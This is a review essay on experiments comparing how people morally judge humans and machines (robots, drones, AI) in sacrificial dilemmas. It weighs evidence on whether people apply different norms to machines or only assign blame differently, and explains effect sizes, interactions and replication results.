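# Do people judge machines by different moral norms? How robust the evidence is

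## How the experiments compare judgments of humans and machines

Since 2015, psychologists and roboticists have run experiments on how people judge a machine that makes a moral decision and whether they would judge a human in its place the same way. The machine may be a repair robot, a self-driving car, a medical computer or a military drone. The results matter to engineers, who sometimes have to decide in advance what a robot will do when every option harms somebody, and who want to know which choices the public will accept.

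Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported the first such comparison in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), using a story about a runaway train in a mine that several later teams adapted. Many studies since then have found a human-robot asymmetry, meaning any difference in how people morally judge a human and a machine that do the same thing in the same situation. Some researchers think people apply different moral norms to machines, while others think the norms are shared and only the blame differs. Some results also suggest that people judge humans and machines alike. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in method, particularly in which question the participants answered.

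### One story, two agents

Most of the experiments use a sacrificial dilemma, a story in which an agent can save several people only by an act that kills one. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) gave Japanese participants a typical version in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is inspecting the rail system of a coal mine and notices that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and the four miners will die. If the agent flips a switch, the train will run onto a long side rail and slow down, but it will kill a single miner working there in a headset.

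The story pauses here, and participants say whether it is morally permissible for the repairman (or the robot) to switch the train. Then they learn what the agent did. It switches the train in half of the versions and decides not to in the other half. Participants rate the agent's blame on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible". After each answer, they explain their reasons in a text box.

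Two agents and two decisions make four versions of the story, which are otherwise worded identically. Each participant reads one version, picked at random. If the average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be the agent, the decision or the combination of the two.

Having each participant judge both agents requires fewer participants, but the first judgment affects the second. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle asked 199 people about one agent and then the other. Of those who judged the human first, 14% thought it morally wrong of him to leave the switch alone, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did the same. With roughly fifty people in each group, these percentages are imprecise, but the order effect is large enough to explain why most researchers show each participant only one agent.

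Other teams vary the design. Hristova and Grinberg (2016), in *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?*, compared a human with two machines, a humanoid robot and an automated system, and collected ratings of rightness, blame and permissibility.

Some participants write in the text boxes that a robot has no moral compass, or that it only follows its program, so the designers should answer for the outcome. Researchers call it moral disqualification when a participant refuses to treat the robot as something that can be blamed or bound by norms. Komatsu and his co-authors also use the text boxes to identify these participants and leave them out of the main analysis.

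### Permissible, wrong, blameworthy

In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, Malle (2021) sorts moral judgments into classes by what people judge and what information they use. Three of these classes matter here.

A norm judgment is a verdict on what an agent may, must or must not do. People can make it before anything has happened, and they usually treat it as a yes-or-no question. A wrongness judgment is a verdict that an act was morally wrong. According to Malle, it applies to intentional acts and is sensitive to why the agent acted. A blame judgment is a verdict on how much blame the agent deserves. Of the three, it draws on the most information: what the agent caused, whether it meant to, its reasons, what it knew and what else it could have done.

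Suppose a lifeguard gets a call that her son has been hit by a car, and she runs out of the building without waiting for a colleague to take over the pool. Most people would still say that lifeguards may not leave swimmers unwatched and that she should have shouted for a replacement first. Yet few would blame her much, because they understand what was going through her mind. Scheutz and Malle cite the philosopher Williston, who likewise argued that a person caught in a dilemma may do something wrong and still not deserve blame.

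Some experimental evidence supports treating the verdicts as separate. Malle reports that in the 2015 mining data, 65% of participants called it permissible for the human to switch the train. If "wrong" were just the opposite of "permissible", about 35% should have called the switch wrong once he had made it, but 49% did. However, different people answered the two questions, and the samples were small. In *Mental states*, a review of when an agent's mind matters to moral verdicts, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) also conclude that people give mental states different weight when judging wrongness, blame and punishment.

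Komatsu and colleagues add a reason specific to robots. People can say what a robot may do by assuming only that it can follow rules, but to blame it they must assume that it can weigh reasons and could have chosen otherwise. Of 240 Japanese participants who read about the robot, 17 rejected it as a moral agent when explaining their permissibility answer, and 37 did so when explaining their blame answer.

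Malle also lists studies that found hardly any separation between these kinds of judgment. O'Hara and colleagues, for example, got very similar ratings whether they asked if a violation was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. Malle replies that such studies asked every question after the act and on the same kind of rating scale, which may have led participants to read the questions as synonyms. That is plausible, but he concedes that nobody has run the comprehensive comparison that would settle it. Until someone does, we can't assume that a difference in blame reflects a difference in norms.

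### "Utilitarian" and "deontological" as labels

Papers in this field often label switching the train "utilitarian" and leaving it alone "deontological". Utilitarianism is the theory that one should bring about the best overall outcome, here the most lives saved. Deontology is the view that some acts, such as causing a person's death, are forbidden even when they would do more good than harm.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes over 80 randomised experiments, from which the researchers concluded that people judge machines by a moral philosophy focused on outcomes and humans by one focused more on intentions. Komatsu and colleagues, however, write that their dilemma is not meant to reveal ordinary people's preferences for philosophical theories. In their view, recent work has undermined, on theoretical, methodological and empirical grounds, the sorting of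 answers into two philosophical camps. They take no position on the mental process behind an answer.

Their caution seems right, because participants can give the same answer for different reasons. A participant who wants the robot to switch the train may be counting lives, but she may equally think that a repair robot has a duty to protect the crew, or that a machine should not hesitate. People's explanations also vary with the wording of the question. Malle reports that when Voiklis and colleagues coded the explanations in the 2015 data, people asked about permissibility mostly mentioned good and bad consequences, while those asked about wrongness referred more to norms and to what the agent had in mind. An analyst who inferred moral theories from these explanations would have to conclude that people switch theories when the question changes.

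### Reading a two-by-two table

The invented scores below are average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Switches the train | Does not switch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Robot | 50 | 30 | 20 |

A main effect is the difference one factor makes, averaged over the other. The human's average blame is 35 and the robot's is 40, so the main effect of agent is 5 points. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here switching adds 30 points of blame for the human and only 20 for the robot, so the agent-by-decision interaction is 10 points. This is because the robot gets 10 points more blame than the human for doing nothing, while both get the same blame for switching.

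Changing one cell can move the main effect and the interaction in opposite directions. If the robot that switches were rated 60, the robot would score 10 points higher than the human whether or not it switched, which is a main effect with no interaction. If that rating were 40 instead, the robot's average would fall to 35, the same as the human's, so the main effect would vanish while the interaction doubled to 20. A headline such as "people blame robots more" is therefore incomplete without a description of what the robot did.

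To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert differences into Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. An interval that includes zero is consistent with there being no difference.

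Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Power rises with the number of participants, and detecting an effect half as large with the same power takes about four times as many. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, participants in the two countries combined blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, with an effect size (d) of 0.36. Among the American participants alone, d was 0.24 and not statistically significant, meaning that a difference this large could too easily have arisen by chance. The American sample was about 40% smaller than the Japanese one, and Komatsu and colleagues attribute the nonsignificant result partly to the smaller sample's lower power.

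Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan of their hypotheses, sample and exclusions before they collect data, so they cannot quietly choose the analysis that gives the best result.

### Whether machines should decide at all

Discussions of this literature often conflate three claims: that people dislike machines making moral decisions, that people set machines different norms, and that people blame machines differently. The best-known evidence for the first claim is *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). Bigman and Gray ran nine studies with participants from the United States and Canada, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They preregistered most of the studies and planned for about 120 people per condition, since 105 would give them a 95% chance of detecting a medium effect. They also included an extra study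 with ambiguous results in their supplement to guard against publication bias, the distortion that arises when significant results are more likely to be published.

In the first study, participants read that either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car model. They then rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was appropriate for that agent to make these decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them. The combined ratings averaged 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program (d = 1.60). A study of parole decisions found almost the same effect size.

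People may have rated the machine lower only because they expected it to decide badly, so Bigman and Gray told participants how the decisions turned out. In one story, a child faces paralysis, and either a doctor or a computer called HealthComp decides on an operation that carries a 5% risk of death. When the child died, participants rated the doctor 2.81 and HealthComp 1.91. When he recovered fully, the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71. In a study of a drone strike, participants rated the human officer above the computer and rated both higher after a successful strike, but the gap between officer and computer did not differ significantly between successful and unsuccessful strikes.

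Some of these stories described the human as having a "great capacity" for compassion and the machine as having none, which biases the comparison in the human's favor. When Bigman and Gray removed those descriptions from the drone story, the gap remained (d = 1.03).

The strength of the aversion depends on how it is measured. When participants chose between a doctor and a computer with equal success rates, 7% picked the computer. When the computer succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% picked the computer. But among participants who rated only one of the two, a higher success rate made no significant difference. Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, and participants' ratings of the machines' minds statistically accounted for much of the gap. However, giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it describe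 its emotions led participants to credit it with somewhat more feeling, but did not make them significantly more willing to let it decide. The evidence that perceived mind causes the aversion is therefore weaker than the evidence that the aversion exists.

These results don't establish that people apply different moral norms to machines. Participants rated who may make the decision, whereas a norm judgment would concern what the decision should be. A parent may refuse to let a first-year medical student decide about surgery and still think that whoever decides should operate. Because HealthComp always operates and the drone's computer always fires in the stories, we also can't tell whether participants would have wanted a machine to act where a human should hold back.

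Both lines of research use the word "permissible", which makes it easy to miss that they mean different things by it. Bigman and Gray mean that an agent may hold the power to decide, while Komatsu and colleagues mean that it may perform a particular act. In Komatsu and colleagues' American sample, 54.8% found the sacrifice permissible for a robot and 56.8% for a human. That is almost no difference, even though Americans in other studies are strongly averse to machines deciding at all.

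Bigman and Gray state that they examined only the permissibility of making moral decisions, and they list blame as an open question. It would be hard to guess from their results whether people would blame a machine more or less than a human. Someone who thinks HealthComp should never have had the job might blame it more for the child's death, or blame it less and hold the hospital responsible instead.

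## The case that people hold machines to different norms

People who would rather not have machines make moral decisions may still have views on what a machine should do when it has to make one. Malle and colleagues studied these views in 2015 and concluded that people apply different norms to humans and robots. They reported that people expect a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blame a robot more than a human for not doing so.

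### The mining experiments

Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments with the mine story, with 157 and 159 participants. Of the participants who judged the human, 65% called it permissible to divert the train, compared with 78% of those who judged the robot. Verdicts on what the agent actually did differed more. The blame scores below, out of 100, come from the second experiment.

| | Human | Robot |
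|---|---|---|
| Called diverting the train wrong | 49% | 13% |
| Called not diverting it wrong | 15% | 30% |
| Mean blame for diverting | 59.9 | 39.7 |
| Mean blame for not diverting | 11.7 | 29.2 |

Participants were 34 percentage points more likely to judge the human wrong for diverting the train than for doing nothing. They were 17 points less likely to judge the robot wrong for diverting it, so the agent-by-decision interaction is 51 points. Compared with doing nothing, diverting the train also raised blame by 48 points for the human but only about 10 points for the robot.

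The main argument for different norms rests on the finding that people judged the robot less harshly than the human for diverting the train, but more harshly for not diverting it. A stronger expectation that robots will save the larger number would explain both results. Holding both agents to the same norm but thinking the robot less responsible for what it does can't explain the second, because people would then judge the robot less harshly whichever decision it made.

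The direct evidence about norms is weaker. The 13-point gap in permissibility had a p-value of .08, meaning that if people drew no distinction between the agents, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 8% of such experiments. Researchers usually require less than 5%. The case therefore relies on judgments of wrongness and blame, which also depend on what people assume about the agent's reasons. Most participants did not treat the sacrifice as the robot's duty, since only 30% called its inaction wrong. However, the same team found the blame pattern again in later experiments.

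Some later papers misreport the study. A few give the number of people in danger as five instead of four, and others state that participants blamed the robot more overall. Malle and colleagues reported equal overall blame, and the table supports this. Averaged over the two decisions, blame was about 36 for the human and 34 for the robot.

It is also unclear how firmly people hold these norms. In Scheutz and Malle's experiment, judging the robot first more than doubled the share of participants who condemned the human's inaction, to 35%, close to the 30% who condemned the robot's inaction in 2015. Participants seem to have applied the robot's standard to the human. If they were firmly convinced that a human may leave the switch alone, one earlier story should not have influenced so many of them. They may instead work out a standard as they read and then try to be consistent. A defender of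 different norms could reply that people outside the laboratory usually hear about one agent at a time, so their first reaction is the one that matters.

### A robot that thinks and feels

The mine story describes the robot only as advanced and state-of-the-art, so some participants may have pictured a fairly simple device. In the same year, Hristova and Grinberg's *Should Robots Kill?* tested whether people would still judge a human and a robot differently if the robot had a mind like a human's. Each participant read about one of three agents at a metal plant. Cyril is a human. Keido is a humanoid robot from the year 2050 that thinks, feels and decides as humans do but is made of inorganic material. MARK21 is an automated management system that makes its own decisions using the most advanced algorithms.

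A loaded trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workers. In one version, the agent can stop it only by releasing the safety belt of a worker who hangs above the rails, so that his body and tools block the trolley. In the other, the agent can drop a heavy container onto the rails, which kills a worker on top of it. The first death is a means of saving the five, and the second is a side effect.

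Participants first said whether the agent should press the button. After learning that it had, they rated how right the act was, how permissible it was and how much blame the agent deserved, each from 1 to 7. Of the 185 people who filled in the questionnaire, 26 failed a comprehension question, which left 159, or about 27 per version.

| | Human | Humanoid robot | Automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
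| Should make the sacrifice | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Rightness | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Permissibility | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Blame | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The averages are in the direction Malle and colleagues would predict, but only permissibility and blame differed significantly across the three agents. When Hristova and Grinberg compared the agents in pairs, participants found the sacrifice significantly more permissible for the humanoid robot than for the human (p = .046), and no other difference was significant. Judgments of what the agent should do, the plainest norm judgment of the four, did not differ significantly. The permissibility results are also hard to interpret because the scale ran from "not permissible at all" to "it is mandatory", so a higher average could mean that more people allowed the machine to make the sacrifice or that more people demanded it.

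Hristova and Grinberg suggest that participants were more lenient toward the machines because they saw them as lesser moral agents. They don't attribute the results to separate norms. The story gave Keido a human's mental abilities, so participants who saw it as a lesser moral agent either disbelieved the description or thought that being artificial matters in itself. Hristova and Grinberg mention religious beliefs and stereotypes about today's machines as possible reasons.

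Their two versions of the story also bear on whether people judge machines purely by results. One person dies and five survive in both versions, so people who cared only about how many lives a machine saves would have had no reason to distinguish them. Participants found the death more permissible as a side effect than as a means (4.5 against 4.0), and this gap did not depend significantly on which agent was acting. With so few participants per version, however, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between agents.

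Every agent in this experiment made the sacrifice, so the results can't show whether people would condemn a machine for doing nothing. Hristova and Grinberg's follow-up, *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?*, added versions in which the agent does not act. Participants rated it more permissible for the two machines to make the sacrifice than to do nothing, which fits the idea of different norms. But they also blamed the humanoid robot less than the human for its choices, whereas Malle and colleagues found no overall difference in blame.

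### Judging by outcomes or by intentions

Sacrificial dilemmas are a narrow basis for a claim about norms in general. *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, is the largest attempt to go beyond them. It reports the 80-odd experiments that *Why people judge humans differently from machines* builds on, with scenarios that include car accidents, natural disasters, offensive advertisements, biased hiring, surveillance and job losses.

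In one of them, a driver or an autonomous excavator digging up a building site fails to notice a grave and digs through it. Participants answered questions such as how harmful, how intentional and how morally wrong or right the action was. They also said whether they liked the agent, would promote it and would have done the same. They judged the excavator's action more harmful and more wrong than the driver's.

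Hidalgo and colleagues recruited 5,904 U.S. residents through Mechanical Turk. They randomly assigned each participant to read seven or eight scenarios, either all about humans or all about machines, and about 150 to 200 people judged each version. This design avoids the carry-over between agents that Scheutz and Malle found. In a separate exercise, people chose the words that best described each scenario from a list of twenty. Words such as "unjust" linked a scenario to fairness, and words such as "indecent" linked it to purity.

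Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They based this mainly on a statistical model of more than 27,000 responses, in which they fitted the same equation separately to judgments of humans and of machines:

W = constant + B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI

W is how wrong a participant thought the action was, from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong). H and I are how harmful and how intentional the participant thought it was, also from 0 to 1. The last term lets harm count for more when the action seems intentional. If people applied one standard and merely saw machines as having weaker intentions, roughly the same coefficients should fit both sets of judgments. B₂ was similar for humans (−0.163) and machines (−0.168), but B₁ was 0.182 for humans and 0.345 for machines, and B₃ was 0.513 for humans and 0.303 for machines. These coefficients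 imply the following changes in wrongness.

| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| From no harm to extreme harm, if unintentional | 0.182 | 0.345 |
| From no harm to extreme harm, if fully intentional | 0.695 | 0.648 |
| From no intention to full intention, if extremely harmful | 0.350 | 0.135 |

People count unintended harm almost twice as heavily against a machine as against a human, and they judge a very harmful human action much more severely when it is intentional. Hidalgo and colleagues add that people tend to rate a human's action as either deliberate or accidental, while their ratings of a machine's intention cluster around a single middling value. People therefore excuse a human more readily for an apparent accident.

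The summary still exaggerates the contrast. Harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in wrongness for both machines and humans, while intention alone explained 2% or less. The figure for intention understates its role, because intention makes good actions seem better and bad ones seem worse, and these effects partly cancel out. But even a model with both factors and their interaction explained 48% of the variation for humans and 43% for machines. People judge both humans and machines largely by outcomes, but give intention more weight when judging humans.

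The two equations also may not represent two moral standards. Participants rated harm, intention and wrongness in the same questionnaire, after learning who had acted, so someone who disapproved of a machine's action may have rated it more harmful for that reason. The model treats harm and intention as independent of the agent, which Hidalgo and colleagues themselves call a "heroic assumption". The equations also omit what the agent knew and what else it could have done. If participants imagined these differently for humans and machines, the coefficients would differ even if they judged both by the same norm.

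### How well the summary fits the scenarios

Some scenarios fit this claim well. In one, a vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. Participants judged a human driver more favorably than a driverless car, and they seem to have given the human driver credit for meaning no harm.

Other results are harder to reconcile with it. In one scenario, a tsunami threatens a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half of them for certain or attempt a full evacuation that has a 50% chance of success. When the evacuation failed, participants thought the politician's decision was more moral than the algorithm's. They also preferred the politician when it succeeded and everyone survived, although a machine judged by outcomes should be rated well in that case. Participants may have seen the successful politician as acting more intentionally and given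 extra credit for it, but this can't explain their judgments of the failed evacuation, where Hidalgo and colleagues report that participants saw both decisions as equally intentional. The researchers suggest that people forgave the politician because the politician was trying to do the right thing. That is a different sense of "intention", and the questionnaire measured only whether the act was deliberate, not whether its aim was good.

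In three scenarios about advertisements that cause outrage, participants thought the human marketer acted more intentionally than the AI system, but they did not think either behaved worse. In the scenarios about unfair hiring, admissions, pay and policing, they again attributed much more intention to the humans, but their moral judgments differed only slightly. Hidalgo and colleagues infer that people judge unfairness by the outcome and not the intention. If so, people judge humans in these cases by outcome, as they supposedly judge machines.

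The number of scenarios is also less impressive than it looks. The model leaves out 19 scenarios on privacy and job losses because participants did not rate harm, intention and wrongness in them. The job-loss scenarios don't compare a human's act with a machine's, since in each one an employer replaces its staff with either machines or other people. Of the roughly 70 scenarios that remain, 24 are variations on four stories about discrimination, and nine are versions of a single gamble, set in a tsunami, a forest fire or a hurricane. Results from such similar scenarios are not independent confirmations of a general rule.

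Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that their principle is a simplification and does not cover every case. Hidalgo (2021) presented it more confidently in a World Economic Forum article, as a "powerful and simple" first rule of how people judge machines.

The size of the differences depends on the scenario. Hidalgo and colleagues mostly plot the average answers with 99% confidence intervals and describe the gaps in words. They call the gaps large for the tsunami gambles and relatively weak for discrimination, and they found almost none when a demolition crew shredded a flag by mistake. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Hidalgo and two other researchers tested nine scenarios, eight of them from the book, on 625 people from the United Kingdom. The results mostly followed the same pattern, but the effects were smaller. Harm again weighed more heavily in judgments of machines,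 and intention in judgments of humans. Harm, intention and their interaction explained 51% of the variation in judgments of the human but only 27% for the machines. Because the model leaves much of the variation in judgments of machines unexplained, calling those judgments outcome-based describes them only in part.

### The mining story again

Hidalgo and colleagues believe that their principle also explains the mining results. They summarize those results by saying that people blamed humans for pulling the lever and robots for not pulling it. That summary is too strong for the second experiment, where people blamed both the robot and the human more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone.

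They also repeated the study themselves with 711 participants. (A footnote elsewhere in the book gives the sample as 200.) Each participant judged both the human and the robot, and half judged the human first. About half read the original story, and the others read a new version in which the lone miner is the repairman's father or, for the robot, the person who built it.

In the original story, 31% called it wrong for the human to divert the train, and 31% called it wrong for him not to. For the robot, the figures were 21% and 27%, a difference that was not significant. The gap between the two decisions therefore differed by about 6 percentage points between the human and the robot, compared with 51 in the 2015 data. Participants blamed the human more than the robot (45 against 37 out of 100). They also blamed diverting the train more than leaving it alone, but this difference did not depend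 significantly on whether the agent was human or robot. These results give little support to the idea that people want robots in particular to make the sacrifice.

The design may account for some of the shrinkage in the effect, though it is hard to say how much. Scheutz and Malle found that judging a robot first makes people harsher on a human who does nothing. If that happened here, averaging over both orders would have brought judgments of the two agents closer together.

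The asymmetry did appear when the lone miner was the repairman's relative or the robot's creator. In the repairman's case, 39% called it wrong for him to divert the train and 20% called it wrong for him not to. People blamed him more than the robot for diverting it (52 against 38), but blamed the two about equally for doing nothing (30 against 32). Hidalgo and colleagues take this to mean that people expect a man not to sacrifice his father to save four others, but do not expect a robot to spare its builder in the same way.

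People expect different things of the two agents, but this may not be because one is a machine. Many people think sons owe their fathers special loyalty, while few have a settled view of what a robot owes its builder. A human repairman whose former teacher or employer was on the side rail would have been a closer comparison. Without that comparison, the result is compatible with a single norm against killing one's own parent, which applies only to the human because the robot has no parent.

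## The case that the norms are shared and only blame differs

After repeating the mining experiments with many more participants, the team that ran them dropped its original claim. It concluded that people hold humans and robots to much the same norms, but blame a robot more than a human for letting the four miners die. The team thinks this difference comes more from how people judge the human than from how they judge the robot, because people understand why a person might shrink from killing someone and partly excuse him for it.

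### From different norms to different blame

A year after the first mining paper, Malle and Scheutz (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, described the pattern as an asymmetry in blame. From three new studies, they concluded that people blame robots more for inaction than for action, and humans more for action than for inaction. The claim about robots doesn't fit the blame scores from the second 2015 experiment.

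Komatsu and colleagues report that when Scheutz and Malle replicated the mining experiment, they no longer found a difference between people's norms for the human and the robot. Across a series of studies with over 3,000 American participants, blame differed only when the agent decided not to intervene. The agent-by-decision interaction averaged d = 0.25.

The later average of d = 0.25 is a small effect. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, intervening raised blame by about 27 points out of 100 for the human and 19 for the robot, a difference of 8 points, or d = 0.15. On the same scale, d = 0.25 is roughly 14 points. The first published estimate, from the second 2015 experiment, was much larger, at about 38 points.

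The direct evidence for different norms also weakened when Komatsu and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 127 participants from the first 2015 experiment. They found that 73.5% called the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human. The gap shrank from 13 points to 8, and the p-value rose from .08 to .36.

*People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (Malle and colleagues, *Cognition*, 2025) reports thirteen studies of trolley-style dilemmas. As Chen and Xie summarize it in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), people held humans and robots to similar norms, and the distinctive difference was that they blamed humans less than robots for choosing inaction. Earlier papers had described the same difference as robots getting more blame. Saying instead that humans get less blame implies that the difference comes from how people judge humans.

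Thirteen studies are a far better basis than two, but a single research group ran them. Chen and Xie independently tested the part of the claim about norms. In August 2025 they gave the mine story to 1,002 American adults in a preregistered experiment. The same share, 71.1%, called it permissible for the repairman and for the robot to divert the train. When asked what the agent should do, 73.1% said the repairman should divert it and 78.7% said the robot should, a difference that was not significant. With around 250 people reading each version, the permissibility result rules out a gap as wide as the 13 points reported in 2015, but not one of 5 points. The answers about what the agent should do lean slightly toward the original claim.

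Other researchers have continued to cite the 2015 result in its original form. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* says people expect robots to pull the lever. *I Need Your Advice…* (2021), a paper on robots that give moral advice, makes the same assumption. It notes that a robot advising a human coworker could recommend inaction, for which people often blame the human less, or action, which people normally expect of the robot.

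Even if the norms are shared, the adviser still has a problem, because advice that follows them would expose the repairman to more blame. Most people think he may divert the train, and most think he should, yet in the 2015 data they blamed him about five times as much for diverting it as for doing nothing.

### Why people might excuse the human

The proposed explanation concerns how people assign blame after they learn of the decision. Suppose a participant thinks it is permissible for the repairman to switch the train, and then reads that he left it alone. To decide how much to blame him, she looks for his reason. She can imagine hesitating at the switch herself, knowing that moving it would kill a man who has no idea he is in danger. The repairman's hesitation therefore seems understandable, and she blames him less for the four deaths than she otherwise might.

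Another participant reads that a robot left the switch alone. He can't imagine what held it back, or whether anything did, so he has no excuse to offer for it and doesn't reduce its blame. The two participants may agree completely about what ought to happen in the mine.

Komatsu and colleagues write that the lower blame "may be" the result of people's attempts to excuse the human. Scheutz and Malle are firmer in the published version of *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), whose early draft contained the experiment with 199 people. They say the best explanation of the difference is that people grant humans justifications by imagining their experience, but cannot do the same for a machine. They conclude that artificial agents will have to make their justifications explicit for people to accept their decisions.

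In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, people blamed the human less than the robot for holding back (14 and 24 points) but blamed the two almost equally for switching the train (41 and 42). This is a difficulty for the idea that picturing the man's situation lowers blame, because he faces the same choice in both cases and should be blamed less in both.

The reason for intervening is that four lives are more than one, and participants can credit a robot with that reason without imagining anything about its inner life. The reason for holding back is a horror of killing, which people readily attribute to a man but not to a machine. The account therefore predicts a gap in blame only for inaction, provided that sympathy for a man who intervenes adds little to the excuse he shares with the robot. Nobody appears to have tested that assumption.

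Komatsu and colleagues also looked separately at participants who had called the intervention permissible and then learned that the agent refrained. These participants blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human (d = 0.53), compared with about 9 points more among all participants. Komatsu and colleagues argue that these participants saw inaction as violating a norm, so their blame judgments are the most meaningful. A person can think an act permissible without thinking it wrong to refrain, but the two views usually go together. Of the 669 people in Chen and Xie's experiment who called diverting the train permissible, 626 also said that the agent should do it.

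The account predicts the larger gap in this group, since an excuse can only reduce blame that people were already inclined to give. One would also expect this gap if these participants felt that the robot had the stricter duty.

### A pilot, a drone and an AI

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) gives the explanation a harder test, using a military dilemma based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are planning a suicide bombing, and military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on them, but the blast would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI must decide whether to go ahead. The agent launches the missile in half of the versions, despite the risk to the child, and cancels the strike in the other half, despite the risk of a terrorist attack.

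The first of three studies had 720 participants from Mechanical Turk, each of whom read one version. The researchers excluded participants who rejected the machine as a moral agent (29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone). The remaining participants judged the two machines alike, so the table combines the results for both.

| | Human pilot | Drone or AI |
|---|---|---|
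| Called canceling the strike wrong | 26% | 20% |
| Called launching the strike wrong | 15% | 28% |

Blame followed the same pattern. Participants blamed the pilot more than the machines for canceling (d = 0.28) and somewhat less for launching (d = 0.16). Blame for canceling minus blame for launching was about 14 points higher for the pilot than for the machines (d = 0.22).

Malle and colleagues saw two possible reasons. People might think that a human has a stronger obligation to launch, or they might agree about the obligation but accept different justifications from the two kinds of agent. The researchers ran two more studies in which they asked participants what the agent should do before revealing what it did. The share who wanted the strike to go ahead did not differ significantly between the pilot (83.0%), the AI (83.1%) and the drone (80.0%). If people wanted machines more than humans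 to sacrifice the few for the many, a larger share should have favored launching for the machines than for the pilot.

Blame still differed. In the second study, with 549 participants, the extra blame for canceling was about 19 points greater for the pilot than for the AI (d = 0.26). This is better evidence for separating norms from blame than the mining studies, because participants judged what the agent should do, not merely what it may do.

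Malle and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the chain of command. A pilot who launches is doing what his superiors approved, which partly excuses him for endangering the child. If he cancels, he goes against them. People may think of a drone or an AI as more independent of that hierarchy, so the commanders' approval does less to reduce its blame for launching or increase its blame for cancelling.

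The third study, with 556 participants, tested this idea by changing how closely each agent was tied to the command. In one version, the pilot checks in with the commanders and receives full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot had received over 20 points more blame for canceling than for launching, but for the pilot with full authority the difference was only 8.5 points. This pilot's pattern of blame also no longer differed from the AI's in the second study. To make the drone seem less independent, the researchers removed every mention of the word "autonomous" except the first. The asymmetry between the drone and the pilot was then small and not significant (d = 0.11).

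Both results are in the predicted direction, but neither is strong. The change in blame for the pilot missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .07). For the drone, a nonsignificant difference in one study does not establish that the difference was smaller than in an earlier study. Malle and colleagues themselves call the evidence tentative.

The drone story also counts against the explanation that people sympathize with a reluctance to kill. The repairman who refuses to kill in the mine story gets less blame than the robot, but the pilot who refuses to endanger a child gets more blame than the machines. Participants are unlikely to have found the pilot's reluctance harder to imagine than the repairman's. If sympathy with that reluctance were the main influence on blame, they should have excused the pilot more readily than any other agent in the study.

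In both experiments, people seem to take circumstances into account for a human that they overlook for a machine. These are the man's feelings in the mine story and his orders in the air story. This explanation is so broad that it would fit almost any result, because a researcher can usually find some consideration afterwards that applies only to the human. The chain-of-command version is more useful because it predicts what should happen when the story changes.

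It also blurs the line between norms and justifications. A soldier's duty to obey is itself a norm. If participants think this duty binds the pilot but not the drone, they are applying different norms to the two, even though most conclude that both should launch. A yes-or-no question about what the agent should do records their conclusion but not the duties they weighed to reach it.

### What else could produce the same pattern

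The studies measured norm judgments and blame directly, but not whether participants put themselves in the human's place. Malle and colleagues inferred the difference in justifications mainly by elimination. The agents' obligations looked the same but blame differed, so something else that affects blame had to differ. Participants explained their judgments in writing, but the researchers report using those explanations to identify people who rejected the machine as a moral agent, and do not report how often people excused the pilot because of his orders.

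Chen and Xie used a language model to code all 1,002 written reasons by theme. In 14.2% of responses about the repairman and 7.2% of those about the robot, participants said that switching the train is killing, while leaving it alone only allows deaths. People evidently think about killing somewhat more when a human would do it, which is consistent with imagining themselves in his position. But these participants were explaining what was permissible and what should be done, before any decision and without assigning blame. The difference could also mean that a norm against killing comes to mind more readily when the agent is human.

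Norms could still explain the difference in blame, because two people who agree that the agent should switch the train may disagree about how binding that is. One may regard it as the better of two bad choices and the other as a strict duty. If people hold the robot to a stricter duty, they will blame it more for failing, even if just as many say that the human should switch the train. The 2015 finding that twice as many participants called inaction wrong for the robot as for the human fits this explanation, but it also fits people excusing the human more readily. Ratings of how strong the obligation is would help to distinguish these explanations.

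People might also excuse the repairman without imagining his experience, because they know that humans freeze, panic and run out of time. In the story, the robot is "state-of-the-art", which suggests that it has no such weaknesses. If this explanation is right, participants should also partly excuse a robot with a slow processor, even if they are certain that it feels nothing.

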